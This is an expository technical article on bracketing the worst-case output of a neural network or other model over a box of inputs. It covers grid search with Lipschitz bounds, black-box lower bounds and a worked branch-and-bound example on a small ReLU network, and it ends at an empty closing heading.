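# Grid Search and Branch-and-Bound for the Worst-Case Output of a Model over a Continuous Input Region

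## The worst-case output over a box and how it can be bracketed

The worst-case output of a model is the largest value that a chosen output takes over a region of inputs. Engineers need this number when a single bad output could do damage and nobody can list the inputs in advance, as with sensor readings or a country's electricity demand. A continuous region contains infinitely many points, so nobody can evaluate the model at all of them. Grid search evaluates the model at finitely many regularly spaced points and keeps the highest output, which is below the true maximum if that maximum occurs between grid points. Branch-and-bound splits the region into parts, computes an upper bound on the output in each part, and discards the parts that cannot contain the maximum. It ends with a proven limit on how far the best output found can be from the true maximum.

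### The problem and where it arises

Let f be a function with n inputs and a single number as its output. Each input may take any value between its own lower and upper limit, whatever the other inputs do. The permitted inputs then form a box B, and the problem is to find

M = max f(x) over all x in B.

If the model has several outputs, the user picks one of them or a weighted sum, as in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The minimum of f is the negative of the maximum of −f, so a method for maximising also works for minimising. A continuous f always has a maximum over a box, because a box is closed and bounded.

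Power systems offer a plain use. An operator has to decide how much each generator should produce as demand changes, at the lowest cost and within the limits of generators, voltages and lines. The exact calculation is slow, and researchers therefore train neural networks to imitate it. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did this for test systems of 57 to 793 buses (the connection points of a power system), with every load free to vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. Those ranges form the box. For a quantity c that must stay between c_min and c_max, the violation is

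max(c − c_max, c_min − c, 0),

and the worst-case output is the largest violation that any demand in the box can cause. A value of zero means that the network never breaks the limit there. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) posed the same maximisation earlier for generator and line limits. Its solution also includes the demand that produces the largest violation, which an engineer can then inspect.

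In other control problems, a proof of stability depends on the maximum. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compare a fast neural network controller with the slower controller it imitates. They compute γ, the largest difference between the two controllers' commands over the whole input region. Suppose the slower controller steers the system to its target despite disturbances of up to γ̂ in its commands. If γ ≤ γ̂, the network does too, provided that a simple linear rule takes over close to the target. The largest difference among sampled inputs can underestimate γ, and the argument fails if that underestimate is used in the inequality. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) likewise derives guarantees for a controller from certified limits on its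 output.

### A small network with a narrow peak

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies this function. The network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, so the box divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant.

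A network with one input and four ReLUs is enough to show most of the difficulties. On the box [0, 1], let

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 8·ReLU(x − 0.60) − 16·ReLU(x − 0.65) + 8·ReLU(x − 0.70).

| Part of the box | Slope | Output at the left end | Output at the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0.725 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | −7.5 | 0.725 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

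The graph is a gentle slope with a narrow peak. Each straight segment is highest at one of its ends, so the maximum is at one of the five endpoints in the table. It is 0.725, at x = 0.65. The output exceeds 0.5, its value at the right edge of the box, only between about 0.624 and 0.68, which is less than 6 per cent of the box. A grid with spacing 0.1 has points at both ends of the peak's base but none between them, so the highest output it finds is 0.5.

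Listing the pieces works for this example but not as a general method, even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) illustrates this with a standard construction. The function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 over the second half. Each additional copy applied to the output doubles the number of pieces, so 20 copies in a row, with only 40 ReLUs, divide the interval into more than a million pieces.

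### Lower limits from points, upper limits from arguments

Every evaluation gives a lower bound on the maximum M. If f(0.5) = 0.25, then M is at least 0.25, because 0.5 is in the box. The highest output found so far is called the incumbent. Further evaluations can raise the incumbent, but never above M.

No set of evaluations gives an upper limit by itself. The example network equals the straight line 0.5x everywhere on the box except between 0.60 and 0.70. Queries outside that interval therefore return identical answers for both functions, yet the network's maximum is 0.725 and the line's is 0.5. If the weights 8, −16 and 8 were a hundred times larger, the network's maximum would be 40.325, and the answers outside the interval would still be the same. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verification methods, starts from this limitation,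 noting that a network that performs well on a large sample of inputs may still fail on others.

An upper limit therefore needs some fact about the inputs that nobody has evaluated. A number U is a certified upper bound if a proof shows that no output in the box exceeds it. Together with the incumbent it brackets the maximum:

incumbent ≤ M ≤ U.

The difference U − incumbent is the gap. A search with tolerance ε may stop once the gap is at most ε, because the incumbent is then within ε of the true maximum. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) similarly define their problem as finding an interval that contains every output and whose ends lie within a tolerance of the true minimum and maximum.

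One such fact is a limit on how steep the function can be. A Lipschitz constant L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs in the box. The smallest such number for the example is 8.5, its steepest slope. The single evaluation f(0.5) = 0.25 now says something about the whole box, because no input lies more than 0.5 away from the evaluated one. Hence M ≤ 0.25 + 8.5 × 0.5 = 4.5. The bracket runs from 0.25 to 4.5, a gap of 4.25, which is valid and far too wide to be of use. More evaluations would shrink the distances and with them the gap.

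How L is obtained depends on access to the model. A black-box method uses only the outputs at the inputs it queries. A steeper piece may always lie between two queries, so the method cannot establish L, just as it cannot establish M, and its user has to assume a value or obtain one elsewhere. A white-box method also reads the weights. In the example, each ReLU changes by no more than its input does, so the output changes by at most 0.5 + 8 + 16 + 8 = 32.5 times the distance. This constant is valid and easy to compute, but it is nearly four times as large as necessary because the calculation ignores the cancellation between positive and negative weights. With this constant, the bound from the single evaluation grows from 4.5 to 16.5.

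Finding a tight constant is hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate for every ReLU network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, so the running time of every known algorithm grows steeply on the worst instances. The problem remains hard for deep networks with a single input, as *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* shows with the folded functions described above. These results concern the hardest networks. Loose constants are still easy to compute, so in practice a certified bound from L is often easy to get but weak.

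### Three tasks

Someone who asks about the worst case may want a bad input, a proof that the output stays below a threshold, or the maximum output to within a tolerance.

A search for a bad input succeeds if it finds an x in the box with f(x) above a threshold t, which anyone can check by running the model once on x. If the search fails, the worst-case output M may still be above t.

A verifier tries to prove that f(x) ≤ t for every x in the box. It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds", and complete if it eventually decides every query. Incomplete verifiers may return "unknown", usually because their approximation is too coarse for the query. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, although verifiers have become much better on the networks that arise in practice. Proving the property is equivalent to proving that M ≤ t, so Schwan and colleagues treat verification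 as checking the sign of an optimum.

Computing M to within a tolerance requires an input whose output is close to the maximum and a proof that no other input produces a much larger output. A proof with a loose bound is not enough. Strong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle is known to lie between −40 and 80 degrees. An engineer can conclude very little from that range, even if it is correct.

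Gradient ascent can only search for a bad input. It starts at some point, computes the direction in which the output rises fastest, takes a step that way and repeats. Started at x = 0.3 in the example, with small enough steps, it climbs to 0.65, the true maximum. Started at x = 0.9, it climbs to the edge of the box and stops at 0.5. Both runs end where no small move helps, and neither provides a way to tell whether the maximum it found is global or local. The fast gradient sign method, a popular attack on image classifiers, does worse here. It takes one step in the direction of the gradient, all the way to the boundary of the region, so on this box it can only end at x = 0 or x = 1 and always misses the peak. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it, which finds better points but still proves nothing about the rest of the box.

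Gradient ascent is still useful for finding incumbents when another method can supply the proof. Dutta and colleagues alternate between gradient ascent and an exact solver. Their algorithm climbs to a local maximum with output u, then uses the solver to check whether any input in the region gives at least u + δ, where δ is the tolerance. The solver works on a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, which can encode a ReLU network exactly. In the example, with δ = 0.01 and a start at x = 0.9, the first climb would end at an output of 0.5. The solver would then look for an output of at least 0.51 and find, say, x = 0.63, where the output is 0.555. The next climb would reach 0.725. The solver would find no input with an output of 0.735 or more, so 0.735 would be a certified upper bound and the gap would equal the tolerance. The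 procedure must end because each successful query raises the incumbent by at least δ.

A verifier that only decides whether the output can exceed a given threshold can also compute the maximum, by bisection. The user starts with a lower and an upper limit and queries the threshold halfway between them. A proof lowers the upper limit to the threshold, and a counterexample raises the lower limit. In the example, which starts with a bracket of 0.25 to 4.5, three queries lower the upper limit to about 0.78, and nine are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. Each query may be a long search that repeats much of the work of earlier ones, and Strong and colleagues built their own optimiser to avoid this repetition.

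Time limits make bisection results harder to interpret. Giraud and colleagues bisect with a tolerance, and when the verifier runs out of time on a threshold, their procedure raises the lower limit to that threshold even though no input is known to reach it. The upper limit remains a proven bound, but the lower limit may then exceed the true maximum, so a small final gap between them does not show that the upper bound is tight.

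## What finitely many grid points prove

The highest output on a grid is only a lower bound on the maximum M, and a finer grid may not raise that bound. In the example network, whose maximum is 0.725, evenly spaced grids of 5 points and 11 points (spacing 0.1) both give 0.5. An engineer who tried both might conclude that the maximum is 0.5.

### From a grid to an upper limit

A Lipschitz constant L turns the same evaluations into a proof. The covering radius τ is the greatest distance from any point of the box to its nearest grid point. Take any input x in the box. Some grid point lies within τ of it, and over that distance the output can rise by at most Lτ. The output at the grid point is no higher than the best grid value, so

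best grid value ≤ M ≤ best grid value + Lτ.

On the 5-point grid, no input is more than 0.125 from a grid point. With L = 8.5, the steepest slope in the example, the upper limit is 0.5 + 8.5 × 0.125 = 1.5625. The 11-point grid has a covering radius of 0.05, which lowers the limit to 0.925. The incumbent stays at 0.5, so the bracket narrows to [0.5, 0.925].

Using the values at both neighbouring grid points gives a slightly tighter limit. The output between them is at most the average of the two values plus L times half the spacing. On the 11-point grid, the largest of these limits is 0.90, between x = 0.9 and x = 1. No lower limit can be proved from these 11 outputs and L alone, because a function with slopes of at most 8.5 could match all 11 outputs and still reach 0.90 in that interval.

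The way to meet a tolerance ε with the fewest evaluations is to divide the interval into k equal cells and evaluate the midpoint of each. The covering radius is then 1/(2k), so the gap is at most ε when k ≥ L/(2ε). The example needs 8.5/0.02 = 425 cells for a tolerance of 0.01. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2020) give 1 + ⌈L/2ε⌉ evaluations for functions of one input, which is 426 here.

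With several inputs, the number of grid points needed depends on how distance is measured. In the maximum norm, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate, so every point of a cube with side 1/k is within 1/(2k) of the midpoint, however many inputs there are. At the same L, the grid needs 425 cells along each input, or 425ⁿ cells for n inputs. For five inputs that is about 1.4 × 10¹³ evaluations, which would take 160 days at a million evaluations per second.

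### Why no black-box method can always do better

The grid looks wasteful, but on the hardest functions no black-box method can improve on it. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, considers all functions on the unit box with Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm. A method that sees only outputs needs at least

(L/2ε)ⁿ

evaluations to guarantee a tolerance of ε on every one of them. For the L and ε of the example this is 425ⁿ, exactly the size of the midpoint grid.

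The proof uses an opponent who chooses the function after the method has stopped. The box is divided into pⁿ equal cubes, and the opponent answers 0 to every query. If the method makes fewer than pⁿ queries, at least one cube contains none of them. The opponent then chooses a function that is zero outside that cube and rises inside it with slope L to a height of L/(2p) at the centre. Both this function and the zero function agree with every answer. The method has found no value above 0, so it cannot guarantee a tolerance smaller than L/(2p). Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is 0 and gives no information about which cube the opponent will use.

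Proving that a point is a maximum can take far more evaluations than finding it. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, give the example of a constant function. A single evaluation finds a maximiser, since every point is one. Certifying it takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations, because with far fewer, some gap between the points would be wide enough to contain a bump higher than ε. They mention a nuclear engineering calculation in which a higher output means a greater hazard, and a safety authority may want the certificate as well as the point. Certification can take far fewer evaluations when the function stays well below its maximum over most of the box.

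Smoothness lowers the exponent but does not remove it. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) cites a lower bound of order (1/ε)^(n/2) on the worst-case count when the gradient also has a Lipschitz constant and the method can use gradients as well as outputs. ReLU networks do not meet this gradient condition in general, because their slopes jump where a ReLU switches on or off.

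Nesterov's bound applies only to black-box methods, which rely solely on an oracle's answers. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes how this restriction explained a puzzle in convex optimisation. Interior-point methods outperformed methods that mathematicians had proved optimal, because they use the internal structure of the problem and the proofs covered only black-box methods. Similarly, a method that uses a network's weights can finish with far fewer than (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations, although the hardness results for ReLU networks still apply to it.

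### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The covering argument needs a value of L that is guaranteed to be large enough. For a ReLU network, the simplest way to get one is to multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices. This product is a valid L because the norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the trivial bound. In the example, the maximum norm gives 1 × 32.5 = 32.5, the constant found earlier by adding up the weights. The Euclidean norm gives 2 × 19.6, or about 39.2.

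Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds on L. These are optimisation problems in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The best-known one for this purpose is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that LipSDP uses the known range of an activation function's slope, which is 0 to 1 for a ReLU, and minimises a number t whose square root is an upper bound on L. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) describes the result as tighter than the product of norms. In the example, if the slopes are between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 0.5 + 8 + 8 = 16.5 times the distance between two inputs, about half the product bound.

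| How the user obtains L | L | Upper limit from the 11-point grid | Cells for ε = 0.01, one input | Cells for ε = 0.01, five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 8.5 | 0.925 | 425 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| ReLU slopes between 0 and 1 | 16.5 | 1.325 | 825 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Product of layer norms | 32.5 | 2.125 | 1,625 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column assumes that a five-input network has the same constants in the maximum norm. Overestimating L by a factor of c multiplies the number of grid points by cⁿ. With five inputs, using L = 32.5 instead of 8.5 makes the grid about 800 times larger and increases the running time from 160 days to roughly 360 years. Grid users therefore have good reason to work on a tighter estimate of L before they start evaluating points.

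*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that the matrix condition in LipSDP grows with the depth of the network, and that a faster variant, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight. A later version, in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), accepts a separate slope range for each neuron, so it gives local constants. On a small region, many ReLUs cannot switch, so their slope ranges shrink to a single value. In the example, three of the four ReLUs are off throughout [0, 0.60], where the local constant is only 0.5.

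An estimate of L from sampled outputs does not give a proof. If someone estimates L as the steepest slope between neighbouring points of the 11-point grid, every pair gives 0.5, including the pair at 0.6 and 0.7 on either side of the peak. The "upper limit" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, well below the true maximum. Such an estimate can only err on the low side, because the slope between two points is an average of the slopes along the way. Multiplying it by a safety factor helps if the factor is large enough. Here the factor would have to be at least 9. If the three weights that form the peak were a hundred times larger, it would have to be about 1,600, although the sampled outputs would be the same. Bachoc and colleagues therefore assume that L is known, but acknowledge that users of black-box functions rarely know the exact constant.

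### Two grid studies from control theory

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, turns the covering argument into a pass-or-fail test and measures what it costs. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance between the states of a system so that nearby trajectories always approach each other. A proposed metric is valid if a certain function h of the state is at most 0 throughout the box, so the question is whether the worst-case output of h exceeds 0. The test accepts the metric if

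h(xᵢ) ≤ −Lτ at every grid point xᵢ.

If h is at or below −Lτ at every grid point, it is at or below 0 everywhere, because it can rise by at most Lτ between grid points. A rejection is inconclusive, because a valid metric may have grid values between −Lτ and 0.

How fine the grid must be depends on the slack s, the amount by which the true maximum of h lies below 0. On the box [−B, B]ⁿ, with Euclidean distance, a sufficient number of points per axis is

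N ≥ 1 + B√n · L/s.

The required number of grid points grows without limit as the slack shrinks, and with zero slack the formula gives no finite number. The example network's output never exceeds 0.725, but the test for this bound requires every grid value to be at most 0.725 − 8.5τ. The test fails on every grid because some grid point close to the peak always has an output above that threshold.

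Preciado's experiments alternate between a learner that proposes a metric and a grid test that checks it. If the metric fails the test at some points, the learner trains on those points. All the systems in the table have two state variables, and Preciado ran each setting 20 times.

| Metric and system | Training target | Grid | Total points | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial metric, polynomial system | Fixed margin of 0.05 | 121² | 14,641 | 1 of 20 |
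| Polynomial metric, polynomial system | Margin tied to Lτ | 121² | 14,641 | 0 of 20 |
| Polynomial metric, polynomial system | Margin tied to Lτ | 2001² | 4.0 million | 19 of 20 |
| Polynomial metric, damped pendulum | Margin tied to Lτ | 401² | 160,801 | 19 of 20 |
| Neural metric, polynomial system | Margin tied to Lτ | 8001² | 64 million | 13 of 20 |

On the coarsest grid, a learner with a fixed target stopped improving before it reached the slack the test required. Tying the target to Lτ made this worse, because the learner produced steeper functions, the certified L rose by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and the required slack grew faster than the actual slack. On the grid of 2001² points, the fixed target succeeded in all 20 runs, so resolution mattered more here than the training rule.

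The neural metric had only six hidden units, yet just one of its 13 certified versions also passed on the 2001² grid. The median certified L was 413, against 8.6 for the polynomial metric. Preciado points out that a larger certified L can come from a steeper function or from looser bounds, and the experiment does not separate the two.

From the 19 successful polynomial runs, Preciado estimated a median ratio of slack to L of 0.0057. If that ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, the formula would require about 2.5 × 10⁵ points for two state variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. A billion evaluations would be enough for three state variables but not for four. These estimates are rough because the assumption of a constant ratio is untested and the slack was computed from a dense sample, which can only overstate the true slack. Still, a moderate error in the ratio would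 not bring the number of points for six state variables below a billion.

Giving each input its own constant, instead of using a single L, reduced the required margin by only 2 to 11 per cent on three of the metrics. Splitting the box adaptively helped far more. On three metrics that the grid had already certified, an adaptive check finished with 47 to 121 boxes in about 0.04 to 0.12 seconds, while the grid check took about 3 seconds. The two checks prove slightly different margins, so the times are only roughly comparable. On a system with three state variables, the adaptive check certified 11 of 20 runs within its limit of 12,000 boxes and left 9 undecided.

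A grid can also have cells of different sizes from the start. In *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026) want to prove that every trajectory starting within a distance R of an equilibrium approaches it at an exponential rate, down to a small distance r₀. They simulate one trajectory from the centre of each cell. Two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most r·e^(Lt) apart after time t, where L limits how fast trajectories separate, so one simulation can verify a whole ball of starting points. Each ball must be smaller than its distance from the equilibrium, so balls farther out can be larger. If all the balls were the same size, they would have to be smaller than r₀, and covering the region would take on the order of (R/r₀)^d of them in d dimensions.

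Most of those balls are needlessly small. Siegelmann and colleagues instead surround the equilibrium with layers of 3^d − 1 cubes, with the cubes in each layer three times as wide as those in the layer inside it. In their two-dimensional experiments, with R = 0.7 and r₀ = 0.01, the construction starts with 5 layers and 40 cubes, whereas a uniform grid of the smallest cubes would have about 9,800. The method splits any cube that fails the check into 3^d smaller ones, so the final number is higher. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed grows only with the logarithm of R/r₀. It still grows exponentially with d, and without limit as the decay rate to be certified approaches the true one.

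This does not contradict Nesterov's bound, which covers every function with a given L, whereas the theorem on layers also assumes that the system is exponentially stable, which makes the slack grow in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. The choice of L still matters. As Siegelmann and colleagues made their two-dimensional systems more nonlinear, L rose, the cubes needed deeper splitting, and the running time went from 8 to 103 seconds. They describe the method as certifying stability from trajectory data alone, but in their numerical examples they get L from the system's equations.

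### Random points

Random sampling avoids the regular gaps of a grid. If N points fall independently and uniformly in the box, the probability that all of them miss a set with volume fraction p is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

In the example, the inputs with outputs above 0.5 occupy about 5.6 per cent of the box. Eleven random points have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of these inputs and so improving on the 11-point grid, which misses them all. With 80 random points, the chance of finding an output above 0.5 rises to 99 per cent. Coming within 0.01 of the maximum with the same probability takes about 1,830 random points, more than four times as many as the midpoint grid, which also provides a proof.

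The formula shows that after 300 random points, we can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the box's volume has outputs above the highest one found. It doesn't show how high those outputs are. Random sampling is well suited to estimating volume. Siegelmann and colleagues, for example, simulate 20,000 random starting points to estimate what share of the region leads to the equilibrium.

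Suppose L is known and the maximum occurs at x*. Every input within ε/L of x* then has an output within ε of the maximum. In the unit box with the maximum norm, those inputs fill a volume of at least (ε/L)ⁿ, even if x* is in a corner. About (L/ε)ⁿ · ln(1/δ) random points are therefore enough to come within ε of the maximum with failure probability at most δ. This count has the same exponent as the grid's, but the guarantee is weaker because it can fail with probability up to δ. Narrow peaks are also very hard to hit in high dimensions. A peak that spans 5.6 per cent of the range in each of five inputs fills less than a millionth of the box, and a million random points would miss it more often than not.

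### When a finite list of points gives the exact maximum

For some models and input sets, no Lipschitz constant is needed because a finite list of evaluations covers every case. The simplest example is a finite set of admissible inputs. A 10-bit sensor has 1,024 possible readings, and three such sensors have about a billion combinations, few enough to check exhaustively if the model is fast. A single 32-bit floating-point input also takes only about a billion values between 0 and 1. But the list soon becomes too long as inputs are added. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image may keep its value or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits.

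Tree ensembles, such as random forests, have finitely many cases even on a continuous box. Each decision in a tree compares one input with a threshold, so the output stays constant as long as no input crosses any of its thresholds. If input j has kⱼ distinct thresholds inside the box, the thresholds cut the box into

(k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) … (kₙ + 1)

cells with constant output. One evaluation in each cell gives the exact maximum. The product again limits the method to few inputs, since 10 inputs with 20 thresholds each give about 1.7 × 10¹³ cells.

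Some functions also need to be checked only at the corners of the box. A function that increases with every input is highest at the upper corner, and a convex function has a maximum at one of the 2ⁿ corners. Siegelmann and colleagues use this fact to obtain the exact L for their systems with quadratic terms. Preciado uses a similar argument for a metric that does not vary with the state. The matrix in its validity condition changes linearly with one state variable, so checks at the two ends of that variable's range prove the condition for the whole box. The successful grid checks for learned metrics of the same system used between 14,641 and 64 million points.

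## The branch-and-bound algorithm and why it stops

A grid has the same spacing where the output is low as where it is close to the maximum. Branch-and-bound starts with the whole box as a single cell and keeps dividing only those cells that could still contain an output well above the incumbent. To judge a cell it needs a certified upper bound on the output there. The Lipschitz argument for grids supplies one, with the cell's centre c as the only grid point. The covering radius is then half the cell's diameter, the distance between opposite corners, so no output in the cell exceeds

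f(c) + L · diameter / 2.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, used this bound in a branch-and-bound search over the inputs of small neural networks. The example network has one input, so the diameter of a cell is its width w, and with L = 8.5 the bound is f(c) + 4.25w.

### The loop

The search keeps a list of cells that may contain an output more than ε above the incumbent. It first evaluates the model at the centre of the box, which gives an incumbent and an upper bound, and puts the box on the list. Then it repeats these steps:

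1. Choose the cell on the list with the highest upper bound.
2. Cut it in half across its longest edge.
3. Evaluate the model at the centre of each half and compute an upper bound for each half.
4. If one of the new outputs is higher than the incumbent, make it the incumbent.
5. Prune every cell whose upper bound is at most the incumbent plus ε.
6. Stop if the list is empty.

The search splits the cell with the highest bound because that bound is also the bound for the whole box, so splitting any other cell would leave it unchanged. The search cuts the cell's longest edge because the bound depends on the cell's diameter, and this cut reduces the diameter most.

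A pruned cell may contain the true maximum M. Pruning establishes only that no output in the cell exceeds the incumbent by more than ε, so if the cell does contain M, the incumbent is within the tolerance ε of M.

At every stage the listed cells and the pruned cells together cover the box, so M occurs in one of them. If it occurs in a listed cell, it is at most that cell's upper bound. If it occurs in a pruned cell, it is at most the incumbent plus ε. A user can therefore interrupt the search after any round and still have a valid bracket:

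incumbent ≤ M ≤ max(highest upper bound on the list, incumbent + ε).

An upper bound proved in an earlier round remains true, so the program keeps the lowest one it has found, and the global upper bound never rises. Entesari and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single cells. Every point of a half also belongs to its parent, so a half may keep the parent's bound if that is lower than its own. This can happen when there are several inputs. For example, if the parent is a square with sides of length 1 and centre c, its bound is f(c) + 0.707L. The centre of each half is 0.25 away from c, so the output there can be up to 0.25L higher than f(c). Half the diameter of the new cell is 0.559, so the half's own bound can reach f(c) + 0.809L.

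### The example in 47 evaluations

The run below applies the algorithm to the example network with ε = 0.01, working level by level. At each level, it evaluates all remaining cells, which have the same width, prunes those it can, and halves the rest. This order is easier to follow than always picking the cell with the highest bound, and the proof of termination covers both orders.

| Cell width | Evaluations | Incumbent | Highest upper bound | Cells left to split |
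|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2500 | 4.5000 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.3750 | 2.5000 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.5125 | 1.5750 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.5125 | 1.0000 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.6781 | 0.9438 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 6 | 0.6781 | 0.7781 | 2 |
| 1/64 | 4 | 0.7117 | 0.7781 | 1 |
| 1/128 | 2 | 0.7117 | 0.7406 | 1 |
| 1/256 | 2 | 0.7221 | 0.7387 | 1 |
| 1/512 | 2 | 0.7221 | 0.7283 | 0 |

The search prunes nothing for the first four levels. At a width of 1/8, each cell's upper bound is still 0.53 above the output at its centre, and no upper bound falls below the incumbent plus 0.01. At a width of 1/16, the centre x = 0.65625 lies just to the right of the peak and raises the incumbent to 0.678. The search can then remove 13 of the 16 cells. The three that remain are the cell around the peak and the two cells at the right edge of the box, where the gentle slope is highest. The search prunes the right edge one level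 later, and from a width of 1/64 onwards a single cell survives each round until the last.

The search ends with an incumbent of 0.7221, at x ≈ 0.6504, and a certified limit of 0.7321. The true maximum of 0.725 lies between them. A program that records the bounds of pruned cells could report a slightly lower limit of 0.7283, the highest of those bounds. That bound comes from the cell containing the true maximiser, x = 0.65. The search still prunes this cell because no output in it can beat the incumbent by more than 0.00625.

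The level-by-level run takes 47 evaluations, against 425 for the midpoint grid at the same tolerance. Always splitting the cell with the highest upper bound reduces this to 37, because the search finds the peak early and can prune five cells that the level-by-level run splits. Stopping the level-by-level run after 31 evaluations would give a wide but correct bracket of 0.678 to 0.944.

### Why the search must stop

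The proof needs two properties of the bounds.

**Validity.** Each cell's true maximum is at least the output at the evaluated point and at most the cell's upper bound.

**Shrinking gap.** For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, on every cell of diameter at most δ, the upper bound exceeds the evaluated output by at most ε.

The centre bound has both. It is valid if L is a true Lipschitz constant. Its gap on a cell is L · diameter / 2, which is at most ε once the diameter is at most

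δ = 2ε/L.

Suppose the search has just evaluated a cell with a diameter of at most δ. The cell's upper bound is at most its output plus ε, and that output is at most the incumbent, so the search prunes the cell without splitting it. Every cell the search splits therefore has a diameter greater than δ.

The remaining step is to show that halving cannot go on for ever above that size. With n inputs, a cell's diameter is at most √n times its longest edge, so the edge that the search cuts is always longer than δ/√n. If the box has length wⱼ along input j, the search can halve that length at most

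⌈log₂(wⱼ√n / δ)⌉

times before it is too short to cut again (or zero times, if it is too short from the start). Adding these numbers over all n inputs gives a limit D on how many cuts can separate the box from any cell. Each cut turns one cell into two, so the search can create at most 2^(D+1) − 1 cells. It evaluates the model once in each, and then it has to stop. When it does, every cell is pruned, and validity guarantees that M is between the incumbent and the incumbent plus ε.

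In the example, δ is 0.02/8.5, or about 0.00235. This allows nine halvings and at most 1,023 evaluations. The run above reached the ninth halving, but by then pruning had removed nearly all the other cells.

Both properties are necessary. A bound of 40 on every cell of the example would be valid, but its gap would not shrink, so the search would keep splitting forever. Estimating L = 0.5 from the slopes between neighbouring points of the 11-point grid gives a bound that shrinks but is not valid. The search then stops after seven evaluations with an incumbent of 0.5125 and a supposed upper limit of 0.5225, far below the true maximum of 0.725. The program gives no warning, because the pruning and stopping rules work the same way when L is wrong.

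The proof works for any order of picking cells, but it depends on how the search cuts them. If the search always halved cells along the same input dimension, they would get thinner but stay just as long in the other dimensions, so their diameters would never fall below δ.

### What "finitely many steps" means

For the centre bound, "finitely many" means that an upper limit on the number of steps can be calculated from L, the box and ε before the search begins. That limit may be far too large to be useful in practice. For a box with five inputs, each with a range of length 1, and with L = 8.5 in Euclidean distance and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 10 halvings per input and about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ evaluations, which would take 71 years at a million per second. An actual search may finish much sooner, as the example did, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

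The guarantee also requires ε to be greater than zero. At ε = 0 the search may prune a cell only if its upper bound is no higher than the incumbent. In the example, repeated halving produces centres such as 1/2, 5/8 and 21/32, whose denominators are powers of two. The maximiser 0.65 is not one of these fractions, so the incumbent approaches 0.725 without reaching it. Finding the maximiser by gradient ascent would not help, because 0.65 is always less than half a width from the centre of its cell, so the cell's upper bound exceeds 0.725 at every width. The gap tends to zero but never reaches it, so the search never stops. Splitting on the state of a ReLU instead of an input can give an exact answer, since a network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

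A user who only wants to know whether the output can exceed a threshold t may not need a tolerance. The search can stop as soon as the global upper bound is at most t, which proves that the output never exceeds t, or the incumbent is greater than t, which proves that it can. Entesari and colleagues add this rule for verification. In the example, a level-by-level search takes 25 evaluations to prove that the output never exceeds 0.8. The search takes longer as the distance between t and M shrinks, just as it does when the tolerance shrinks. If t is exactly 0.725, the output never exceeds t, but the search never ends, for the same reason as at ε = 0.

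### ReachLipBnB in practice

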